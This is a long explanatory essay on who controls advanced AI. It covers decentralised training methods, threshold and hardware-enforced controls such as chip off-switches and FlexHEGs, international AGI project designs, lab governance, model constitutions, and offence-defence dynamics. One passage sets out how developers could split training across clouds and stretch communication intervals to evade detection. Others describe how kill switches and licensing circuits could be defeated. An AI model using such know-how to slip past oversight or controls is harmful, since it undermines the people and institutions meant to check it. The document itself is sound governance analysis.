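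The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* would let institutions in different countries train a model together without handing over their data. The AI Alliance is a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun is its chief science advisor. Each partner would train a copy of the shared model on its own machines and send only the changed weights to a central team, which would combine them. Every partner, whether an Indian company or an Australian university, could then adapt the result into a model it fully owned, and would have gained some experience of building one.

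The first test, which ended on 1 September 2026, linked four sites in India, Australia and the United States. Training continued when a site lost its connection. But when the sites combined their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had faster machines than the Australian site, and finished its data after receiving only a couple of updates from the Australian site. The team also trained a model on text from a particular culture. This changed how the model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

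The partners in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* plan to build a small model of their own by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if they can find the money and compute. The project's technical website says they may start with an existing open-weight model, in which case they too would depend at first on whichever company had published it. A working group is still drafting the rules on voting and on preventing one member from taking over.

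### How training on many owners' machines works

Tapestry's partners are large institutions, but others want to train models on spare computers all over the world. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, work out from their own batch of data how its weights should change, and pool these changes after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

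A method called DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the computers communicate much less often. Every site starts with the same weights, θ. Site *r* trains alone for many steps and arrives at slightly different weights, θ*ᵣ*. It then shares only the total change, Δ*ᵣ* = θ − θ*ᵣ*. In a simple version, the sites average these changes to get Δ, and all move to the new weights θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the move. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. The sites then repeat the process from the new weights.

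Douillard and colleagues let each site train for up to 500 steps before sharing, which cut communication 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites later work in which going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the compute. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data centre to produce an equally good model. Tapestry's poor result with less frequent sharing suggests the method may also work less well when sites have very different machines, though that was a single small trial.

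Developers can reduce communication further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined both methods with a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each site trained for 30 steps, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes in rounded form, which made the update more than 146 times smaller. Anyone could join or leave, but taking part required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far more than an ordinary household owns.

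Home computers can help train a model if each holds only a piece of it. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and passed the data from one stage to the next over the internet. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as training on H100 chips in a data centre.

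### The distance from the frontier

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest training run of its kind. The model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several standard tests. It scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2, and 80.6 per cent on a test of common-sense reasoning, compared with 84.3. This is a technical success, since Llama 2 had learned from almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 was more than two and a half years old by then, and the companies had far better models.

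Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Marin's planned run would take about five times as many. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had taken about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Companies rarely publish how much compute their training runs take, so the true ratio may be quite different.

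Decentralised training runs have been catching up with frontier runs. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. To see whether decentralised training could keep growing, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train a model like GPT-4. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, larger than any frontier run at the time.

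From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, and that with longer runs they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It doubts that they will catch up this decade. I find it hard to believe that a network of ordinary people could become 3,000 times as large. Bitcoin miners joined because they were paid, and companies with warehouses full of specialised machines soon replaced most of the hobbyists. If a training network paid well enough to reach that size, companies might replace most of its hobbyists too.

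Big companies can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread one enormous training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that it wouldn't need 10 gigawatts of power in one place. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to adopt any improvement that helps them and to stay in the lead. They think small groups will find the later stages of training easier, because those stages need less communication. In one such project, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Some later tests suggested the resulting model was worse than the original.

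### Who controls the result, and who could stop it

Many people can contribute to a model without controlling it. In the Covenant run, software called a validator tested the updates that participants sent in and chose which to include. Whoever sets the validator's rules has considerable influence over what the model learns. That influence ended with the run, because Lidin and colleagues published the weights and anyone can now alter them.

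Pluralis, the company behind Agora, instead splits the model so that no participant holds all of it. Nobody can leave with the complete model, and the contributors could in principle own it together and charge for its use. This would put it between hosted access and open weights. But contributors still have to trust Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues describe a single gatekeeper program that admits machines to the run, and services run by Pluralis that save the model's progress.

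Members could vote on how to use a shared model, perhaps with digital tokens that they earn by lending their computers. Clifton and colleagues, who favour decentralised AI, warn that a rich group could buy enough tokens to win every vote, and that one person can pose as many people by opening several accounts. Secrecy would also be difficult, because members deciding whether to pursue a dangerous discovery would have to be told what it is, and any of them could leak it.

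Training on scattered machines also makes legal limits harder to enforce. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which a network the size of Folding@home could exceed. Thousands of small sites are harder to find than a large data centre. Kryś and colleagues describe how a developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest job. In one Prime Intellect run, the sites communicated only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could make the communication pattern harder to recognise by waiting longer. Cloud companies could detect some of these split runs by checking who their customers are and comparing records, but they would learn nothing about machines in people's homes.

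Stopping a run is still fairly easy, because the existing networks depend on central points. A court could order Pluralis to shut its gatekeeper. Participants in the Covenant run exchanged their updates through storage provided by one company, Cloudflare, which could have closed their accounts. Developers want to remove these central points so that contributors don't have to trust anyone in charge. If they succeed, there will be no central party that a government could order to stop a dangerous run.

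## Authority shared among several parties

In the training networks described above, whoever runs the central gatekeeper can stop everyone else. One answer is to keep the chips, the weights or the power to approve a training run in one place, but to require several independent parties to agree before anyone can use them. Armies use the same principle when they require two officers to launch a nuclear missile.

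Under threshold control, an action needs the consent of a set number of independent keyholders. In a "2 of 3" arrangement, any two of the three keyholders can approve the action.

### How several people can hold one key

The simplest method uses digital signatures. Each keyholder has a private key, a long secret number used to produce signatures nobody else can forge. A chip or program acts only after it has counted enough valid signatures.

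A single secret, such as the password to an encrypted file of weights, needs a different method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 2 of 3 scheme, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and recover the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing about it because a single point is equally consistent with every possible secret.

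Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, with numbers wrapping round at 11 as hours do at 12. The three holders get *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. The step from 10 to 2 is −8, which wraps round to 3. The first two holders can therefore subtract 3 from 10 to find the secret, 7. If *k* holders must cooperate, a curve of degree *k* − 1 replaces the line. Real systems use a very large number instead of 11.

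Once the holders of a split secret combine their shares, whoever runs the computer they used may have the whole secret and can keep it. Using separate signatures avoids this problem.

### What the threshold does

Suppose each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of consenting to an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a proper use, independently of the others. If *k* of *n* must consent, the chance that an abuse goes ahead is the sum, from *i* = *k* to *n*, of

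C(*n*, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. For 2 of 3, this is 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001, or 2.8 per cent. A proper use fails if at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse, so the same sum gives that chance when it starts from *n* − *k* + 1.

| Consent required | Abuse goes ahead | Proper use blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
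| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Unanimity among three holders makes abuse very unlikely but blocks more than a quarter of proper uses. A majority of five is better than a single holder on both counts. The right threshold depends on whether allowing abuse or blocking proper use would do more harm. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights, so a high threshold makes sense there. It would make less sense for an AI system that a hospital needs every day.

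Under majority rule, adding keyholders helps only if each is more likely than not to refuse an abuse. If a convincing fake emergency gave each keyholder a 60 per cent chance of consenting, a 3 of 5 rule would let the abuse through 68 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a 3 of 3 rule.

The figures also depend on the keyholders being independent. If three of the five always do what the same government wants, that government can meet the 3 of 5 threshold by itself, and the other two can neither stop it nor act without it. The chances of abuse and of wrongful blocking both return to 10 per cent, as if there were only one keyholder. If only two of the five always do what the same government wants, both chances are 2.8 per cent, the same as with three independent keyholders.

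This kind of dependence can be hard to see in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate owners and boards, but in June 2026 both gave way to the same government.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed threshold control over the world's AI chips in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on his programme to speed up defensive technologies. He would prefer to make people legally liable for harm their AI does. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

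Each new industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. If one body withheld its signature, industrial AI chips all over the world would stop, and the other two could not overrule it.

The same signatures would work on every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one company or country and spare the rest. Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record very hard to alter. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety laws. An all-or-nothing switch would make that exemption difficult. It would also be hard to use against a rival,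 since a body that tried would have to shut down its own allies too.

However, the bodies could not stop a single abuser without stopping everyone else's use of AI too. If a company were using AI to prepare a coup, the bodies would also have to cut off hospitals and the people trying to expose the plot. They would probably hesitate as long as they had any doubt.

Buterin expects the switch to do developers little harm until somebody uses it, but requiring unanimous approval every week could easily cause a shutdown by accident. If each body independently missed 1 per cent of weeks, through error or political pressure, there would be a 79 per cent chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year. A 2 of 3 rule would reduce that to about 1.5 per cent, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop a dangerous system.

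Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt. The activist with a small open-weight model on her own computer could keep using it, and Buterin thinks having to go online every week would be annoying enough to keep the scheme from spreading to home computers. The exemption protects individual freedom, but it also limits how long the scheme can work. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years, and he calls the switch a stopgap.

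### Chips that can prove what they did

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would allow more selective control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that would sit between the chip and the outside world and could inspect everything passing in or out. If anyone tried to break in, the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and might also permanently disable the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

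The guarantee processor could sign records of what the chip had done. If three devices helped train a model, they could combine their records into a statement that the total number of operations was below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. Two rival states could use such statements to check each other's promises. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above a certain size unless particular governments had signed a licence.

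The number of signatures required for a licence determines who has power over the chips' owners. If any one of five governments can grant the licence, an owner is cut off only when all five refuse, but if all five must sign, any one of them can cut the owner off. Petrie and colleagues consider both designs.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets different thresholds for different actions. Changing the rules would require every approver's signature, and the approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, which would force everyone to install the latest version. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so no single state could shut everything down by refusing to sign. But with only three approvers, two could make demands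 of the third by threatening to let the rules lapse.

Unanimity has a drawback here too, because the rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. If the rules were instead decided by vote, a coalition could pass one that slowed down the type of chip its rival relied on. Major states would therefore insist on a veto. Giving each state several representatives with separate votes would not help much, since governments would have a reason to make them vote as a bloc.

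The same work suggests protecting users with a baseline that no vote could remove, which it compares to a bill of rights. Even if the rules expired, a small enough group of chips could still run anything, and models that authorities had already approved as safe could keep running. Few other proposals for shared control give individuals something the keyholders cannot take back. The baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in something designed to resist changes.

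FlexHEGs also have limits that better engineering will not remove. A guarantee processor cannot detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to fix them or to exploit them. A state that secretly learned to break the locks on its own chips could veto any change to the rules while everyone else remained bound by them.

That last danger is one reason *International Security Applications* favours using the chips mainly to verify promises. If one side cheats and the other detects it, the other side can respond immediately, because nothing has locked its own chips. A simple model shows when two powers would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each of them, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Winning a race is worth *W*, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise whoever broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. Breaking it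 does not pay if

*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 74 per cent. But if AI research sped up as much as in Davidson's fast case, a few months of undetected cheating might push *p* above that.

### How close the hardware is

A practical design must also withstand attackers who have laboratories. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number, and the signature adds to the circuit's allowance, which falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops working. Old licences can't be reused because the random number is different each time. Petrie estimates that 10,000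 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

He recommends that several independent parties control the signing keys, because anyone who stole a single master key could license unlimited use. Each licence would work on only one circuit, unlike Buterin's signatures, which work on every chip. The keyholders could therefore cut off one owner without affecting the others, which would help against a thief but also allow favouritism.

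Nobody has yet built hardware that could enforce a treaty in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. A system that starts a training run only after several parties have signed is in the lowest category, "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who the signatories would be or what should happen if one of them doesn't reply. Off-switches built into chips still need research and development.

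Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If chip makers had started in December 2026, the controls would be widespread enough some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Buterin's scenario, the danger might arrive within about five years of January 2025, so his switch could easily come too late.

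*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would run for years with few guarantees or none. Rapid growth in compute would partly solve this. If the world's AI compute kept tripling each year and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would make up less than a tenth of the total after a little over two years. But those chips would still provide as much compute as the whole world had when the locks were introduced, and better training methods would let people do more with it.

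Tracking the location of chips is much closer to being practical. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was still considering in November 2026, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The law would serve one government's export controls, so it would strengthen that government's control over chips without giving other parties a share of it.

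### An international project and worldwide shareholders

Better chips would not settle who should hold the keys. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a number of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964, with votes in proportion to expected use. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, however, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

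The allies accepted these terms quickly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them, and it did. From 1973 its share of the votes could not exceed 40 per cent. Intelsat also achieved its purpose, with satellites covering every inhabited continent within five years. Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a big technological lead will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. But a lead in superintelligence might give a country the power to ignore its partners at a renegotiation, which the United States did not get from its lead in satellites.

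Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the precedent into a detailed plan, but warns that many of the details are surely wrong. The United States and eight allies would found the project, hire one or more companies to build the AI, and ban all other large training runs for AI research in their territories. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most things alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

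Under these rules, no coalition could outvote the United States, but the United States would need five other founders to agree to any major decision. The two-thirds voting requirement constrains it less than it appears to. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity as non-voting shares. If they bought all of it, and the two-thirds requirement applied only to voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote. It would then meet that requirement by itself, and the need for five other founders would be the only constraint. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the founder requirement, perhaps by oversight.

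The plan also has physical safeguards. The founders would each hold part of the key to the encrypted weights, if this is technically feasible, and two thirds of them would have to cooperate to decrypt the model. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States. A US government that seized them while the weights were decrypted might get a working copy, unless tamper-proof chips prevented it or another founder used the kill switch in time. If any founder could use the switch alone, and each had a 10 per cent chance of using it wrongly in a crisis, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 61 per cent.

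Another problem is that the draft treaty puts off the permanent terms until as late as five years after the project has built AGI. By then the allies may have very little left to bargain with.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers to start from existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and people and institutions all over the world would buy shares in them. The companies would strengthen their corporate governance, governments would set rules for responsible development, and the arrangement would reduce the risk of a state taking the companies over. Countries could add international agreements where feasible. Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" but thinks it more practical than something like Intelsat, especially if there is little time.

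Selling shares in an AI project is probably a more practical way to distribute ownership than a treaty, because anyone with savings can buy a share without waiting for governments to agree. Foreign ownership would also give other countries a stake in the project's success. But shares spread profits much more reliably than they spread control. Richer investors can buy more votes, millions of small shareholders seldom act together, and the government of the country where the company is based can overrule all of them.

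### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Shares may carry almost no control. Fortune reported in October 2026, a month before Anthropic went public, that the company's public shareholders would have very little say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through their own company, one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else. They keep those votes even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose them only if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

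This arrangement divides authority between the trustees and the founders, but it is not threshold control, because most decisions need the agreement of only one of the two groups. The trustees could still matter a great deal, because they can replace most of the directors and have less to gain than the founders from a higher share price. How far outsiders can count on this depends on how easily the company can amend the trust's powers.

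Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, although it initially owned only about a quarter of the shares. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. These formal powers are strong, but the two boards began with largely the same members, so at first the foundation provided little independent oversight.

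Formal power may also be of little use in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Only the board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last without the consent of the employees and Microsoft.

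Whether that was a failure of oversight or a useful check depends on who was right about Altman. Either way, the employees had influence because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI took over the research, as Davidson and colleagues expect, a company could ignore a walkout, and only the AI systems doing the work could refuse to do it.

### Models that refuse to help

Anthropic has tried to train its models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values it wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that a power grab has always needed, and to refuse to help with an illegitimate one even if the request comes from Anthropic.

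Claude is supposed to judge whether a person's pursuit of power is legitimate by asking whether they are using fair methods, such as winning an election, or fraud and coercion. It should also ask whether courts, the press or other institutions can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Most of this is a matter of judgement, but Anthropic also sets a fixed rule that Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever the argument or instruction.

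Such training could restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide, but it is a poor substitute for having many people who may each judge an order differently. Copies of Claude have the same weights and will mostly reach the same conclusion, so for threshold control a million of them count as a single keyholder. If a plotter finds a description of a coup that makes it seem lawful, that description will probably work on nearly every copy. Buying models from several developers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would help an army somewhat, but those models learn from much of the same text and could share the same blind spots.

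Anthropic writes the constitution, can rewrite it, and asks Claude not to resist being corrected, retrained or shut down through the company's legitimate processes. This is sensible because a model with bad values might otherwise resist having them changed. But it means Claude can refuse a task and still cannot stop Anthropic from training a successor that accepts it. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general-access models, and that some models it trains for specialised purposes do not fully fit it. Someone planning a coup would have more use for a specialised military or hacking model than for the public version of Claude.

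One remedy is to apply threshold control to training. In Forethought's plan for an international project, setting limits on the AI's constitution is a major decision, and those limits should rule out loyalty to any one country or person. Six founders would have to approve what the model may be loyal to. Checking that the developer had obeyed would be harder. A published constitution does not prove that a company trained its models to follow it, and tests may miss a hidden loyalty. Petrie and colleagues think guarantee processors might one day confirm that a developer had trained a model on a particular constitution, but they consider this an open problem. For now, outsiders have to rely on auditors the company chooses to admit and on employees who see the training and are willing to talk about it.

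## Attack and defence when many people hold powerful AI

Keyholders who can switch off a data centre still cannot switch off the models people already run on their own machines. If such a model could help one person kill millions, everyone's safety would depend on how many people wanted to do it and how well the rest could protect themselves.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines this danger for technology in general. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom treats this difficulty as luck, and imagines that physicists had instead found an easy way to build a bomb from common materials. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have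 collected all the materials. Some people would then have destroyed cities out of hatred or delusion, or for ransom.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

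A technology can be dangerous in this way without being easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

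Bostrom is unsure whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is steadily becoming easier to destroy, and warns about the costs of relying too heavily on governance.

### How rare attackers add up

Suppose *N* people have access to a dangerous capability. Over some period, each has a chance *p* of trying to cause a catastrophe, and each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding. One person causes a catastrophe with probability *pq*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *pq*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

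1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*.

The inputs below are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q*.

| People with access | Chance that each one tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1% |

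Better defences reduce *q*. In the second row, *q* is a tenth of its value in the first, and the risk falls from 63 to 10 per cent. But Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. If one person in a million would, the risk returns to 63 per cent despite the better defences. It also returns to 63 per cent if the second row describes a single year and nothing changes for ten years.

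When *Npq* is much larger than 1, even a big improvement in defence may achieve little. If a billion people had access (*N*), one in a million tried to cause a catastrophe (*p*) and a tenth of the attempts succeeded (*q*), there would be about 100 catastrophes. Defences that cut the success rate tenfold would still let through about ten.

Attempts are not really independent, since all attackers face the same defences. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the defences stop every attempt and a 1 per cent chance that they stop none. The average *q* is still 1 per cent, but the risk in the second row drops from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. That lower figure covers only one kind of weapon. If AI kept producing new kinds, each with a separate 1 per cent chance that no defence works, the risk after 100 of them would be 63 per cent.

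Reducing the number of would-be attackers may help less than the formula suggests. Bostrom estimates that halving it might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The table would show a bigger improvement because it treats the inputs as known, but the destructive power of a new weapon is uncertain. It might let one attacker kill a million people, or everyone alive. Halving the number of attackers matters only in the narrow range of cases where the original number would have devastated civilisation and half that number would not.

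### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, tries to lower *q* without creating a ruler. It builds on Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first if possible. Buterin mostly emphasises speeding up protective technologies, and he adds a political requirement.

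To count as d/acc, a technology must make protection easier relative to attack without handing more power to a central authority. A medieval castle does not qualify, because it protected the people inside but made them depend on a lord. In *d/acc*, Buterin contrasts castles with the defences of democratic Switzerland and of Zomia, a mountainous region of Southeast Asia where people long lived largely outside state control.

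The programme covers four fields. For biological defence, Buterin wants clean indoor air, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and vaccines with openly published designs. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which can keep a town running when the grid fails. Cyber defence relies heavily on cryptography, such as proofs that let people show they are citizens without revealing who they are. Information defence helps people judge what is true without an official arbiter. Buterin's examples are Community Notes, which lets users of a social network attach corrections to misleading posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

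He describes a pandemic in 2042 to show how these would work together. A virus appears that might have been five times as bad as Covid in an earlier age. A software update lets pocket devices detect it in the air. Most buildings already filter their air, and about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The virus is gone in two months. The numbers are plausible in principle. If each infected person would normally infect three others and filters halved that to 1.5, other precautions would need to prevent only a little over a third of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink.

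Buterin thinks that free societies depend on easy defence. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest among them takes power, or to accept a protector who then never gives up power. If he is right, better defences are one of the few measures that would reduce both the risk of catastrophe and the risk of concentrated power, because frightened people would have less reason to want a ruler.

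He also explains why he would keep both conditions and the acceleration. He argues that a central authority can itself create dangers or make mistakes, and cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air. He also argues that slowing all technology would reward anyone who secretly continued, although he concedes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far.

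It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive, as with AI that finds flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI for defence may speed up the matching offensive abilities. Even perfect judgement about this would not be enough in every field, because, as Bostrom points out, differential development cannot solve a problem if destruction remains easier than protection once every possible technology exists.

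Buterin was more convinced by another criticism, that there may be too little time. If AI matches humans within three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, most buildings will not have filters by then. His proposed off-switch for AI chips was partly a response to this concern. He also suggests that making owners legally liable if an AI hacks into their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe could speed up some of the work. Every company with a server or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it.

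### When both sides invest more

Wide access to AI would strengthen both attackers and defenders, and it is not obvious which side would benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how the offence–defence balance changes as both sides put in more effort. They found that in some kinds of conflict, increases in effort by both sides help attackers at first and defenders later.

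In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. Attackers put in effort *A* and defenders effort *D*, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Each side finds a random set. The attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed, and the expected number of these is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

If a program has ten flaws and attackers and defenders each find one at random, the attackers will have, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defenders don't know about. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if both find all ten. An AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws could therefore make software less safe for some years and then much safer.

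Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a point that the defenders fully cover is safe. Second, with enough effort they can cover every point. Third, with less effort they leave gaps that an attacker can exploit. Fourth, an attack succeeds overall only if it succeeds at some point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a navy cannot build a solid wall of them without their getting in one another's way. If each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time and the two sides fire equal numbers, ten missiles produce one hit on average and 1,000 produce 100. It is unclear whether the pattern would hold for swarms of drones, which can hover and coordinate.

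The software model simplifies real software in important ways. It assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that defenders fix every flaw they find. It also leaves out a possible advantage for defenders. If everyone uses similar AI tools, both sides will tend to find the same flaws, so attackers will know of fewer flaws that defenders have missed.

Defenders also have to make the effort to find flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this problem for organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. If attackers find all ten flaws in the example and a company's staff find only five, the attackers can use the other five. A hospital with old computers and no security team may therefore be worse off for years after the largest software companies have become safer.

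### What AI has done for hackers and defenders

A large natural experiment began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 organisations that had access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The number found by their own security teams rose from about four a month per organisation to 32. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

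Companies without Mythos seem to have benefited a little too. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, now had to compete with the Glasswing companies' own AI. A researcher who had worked only on those companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

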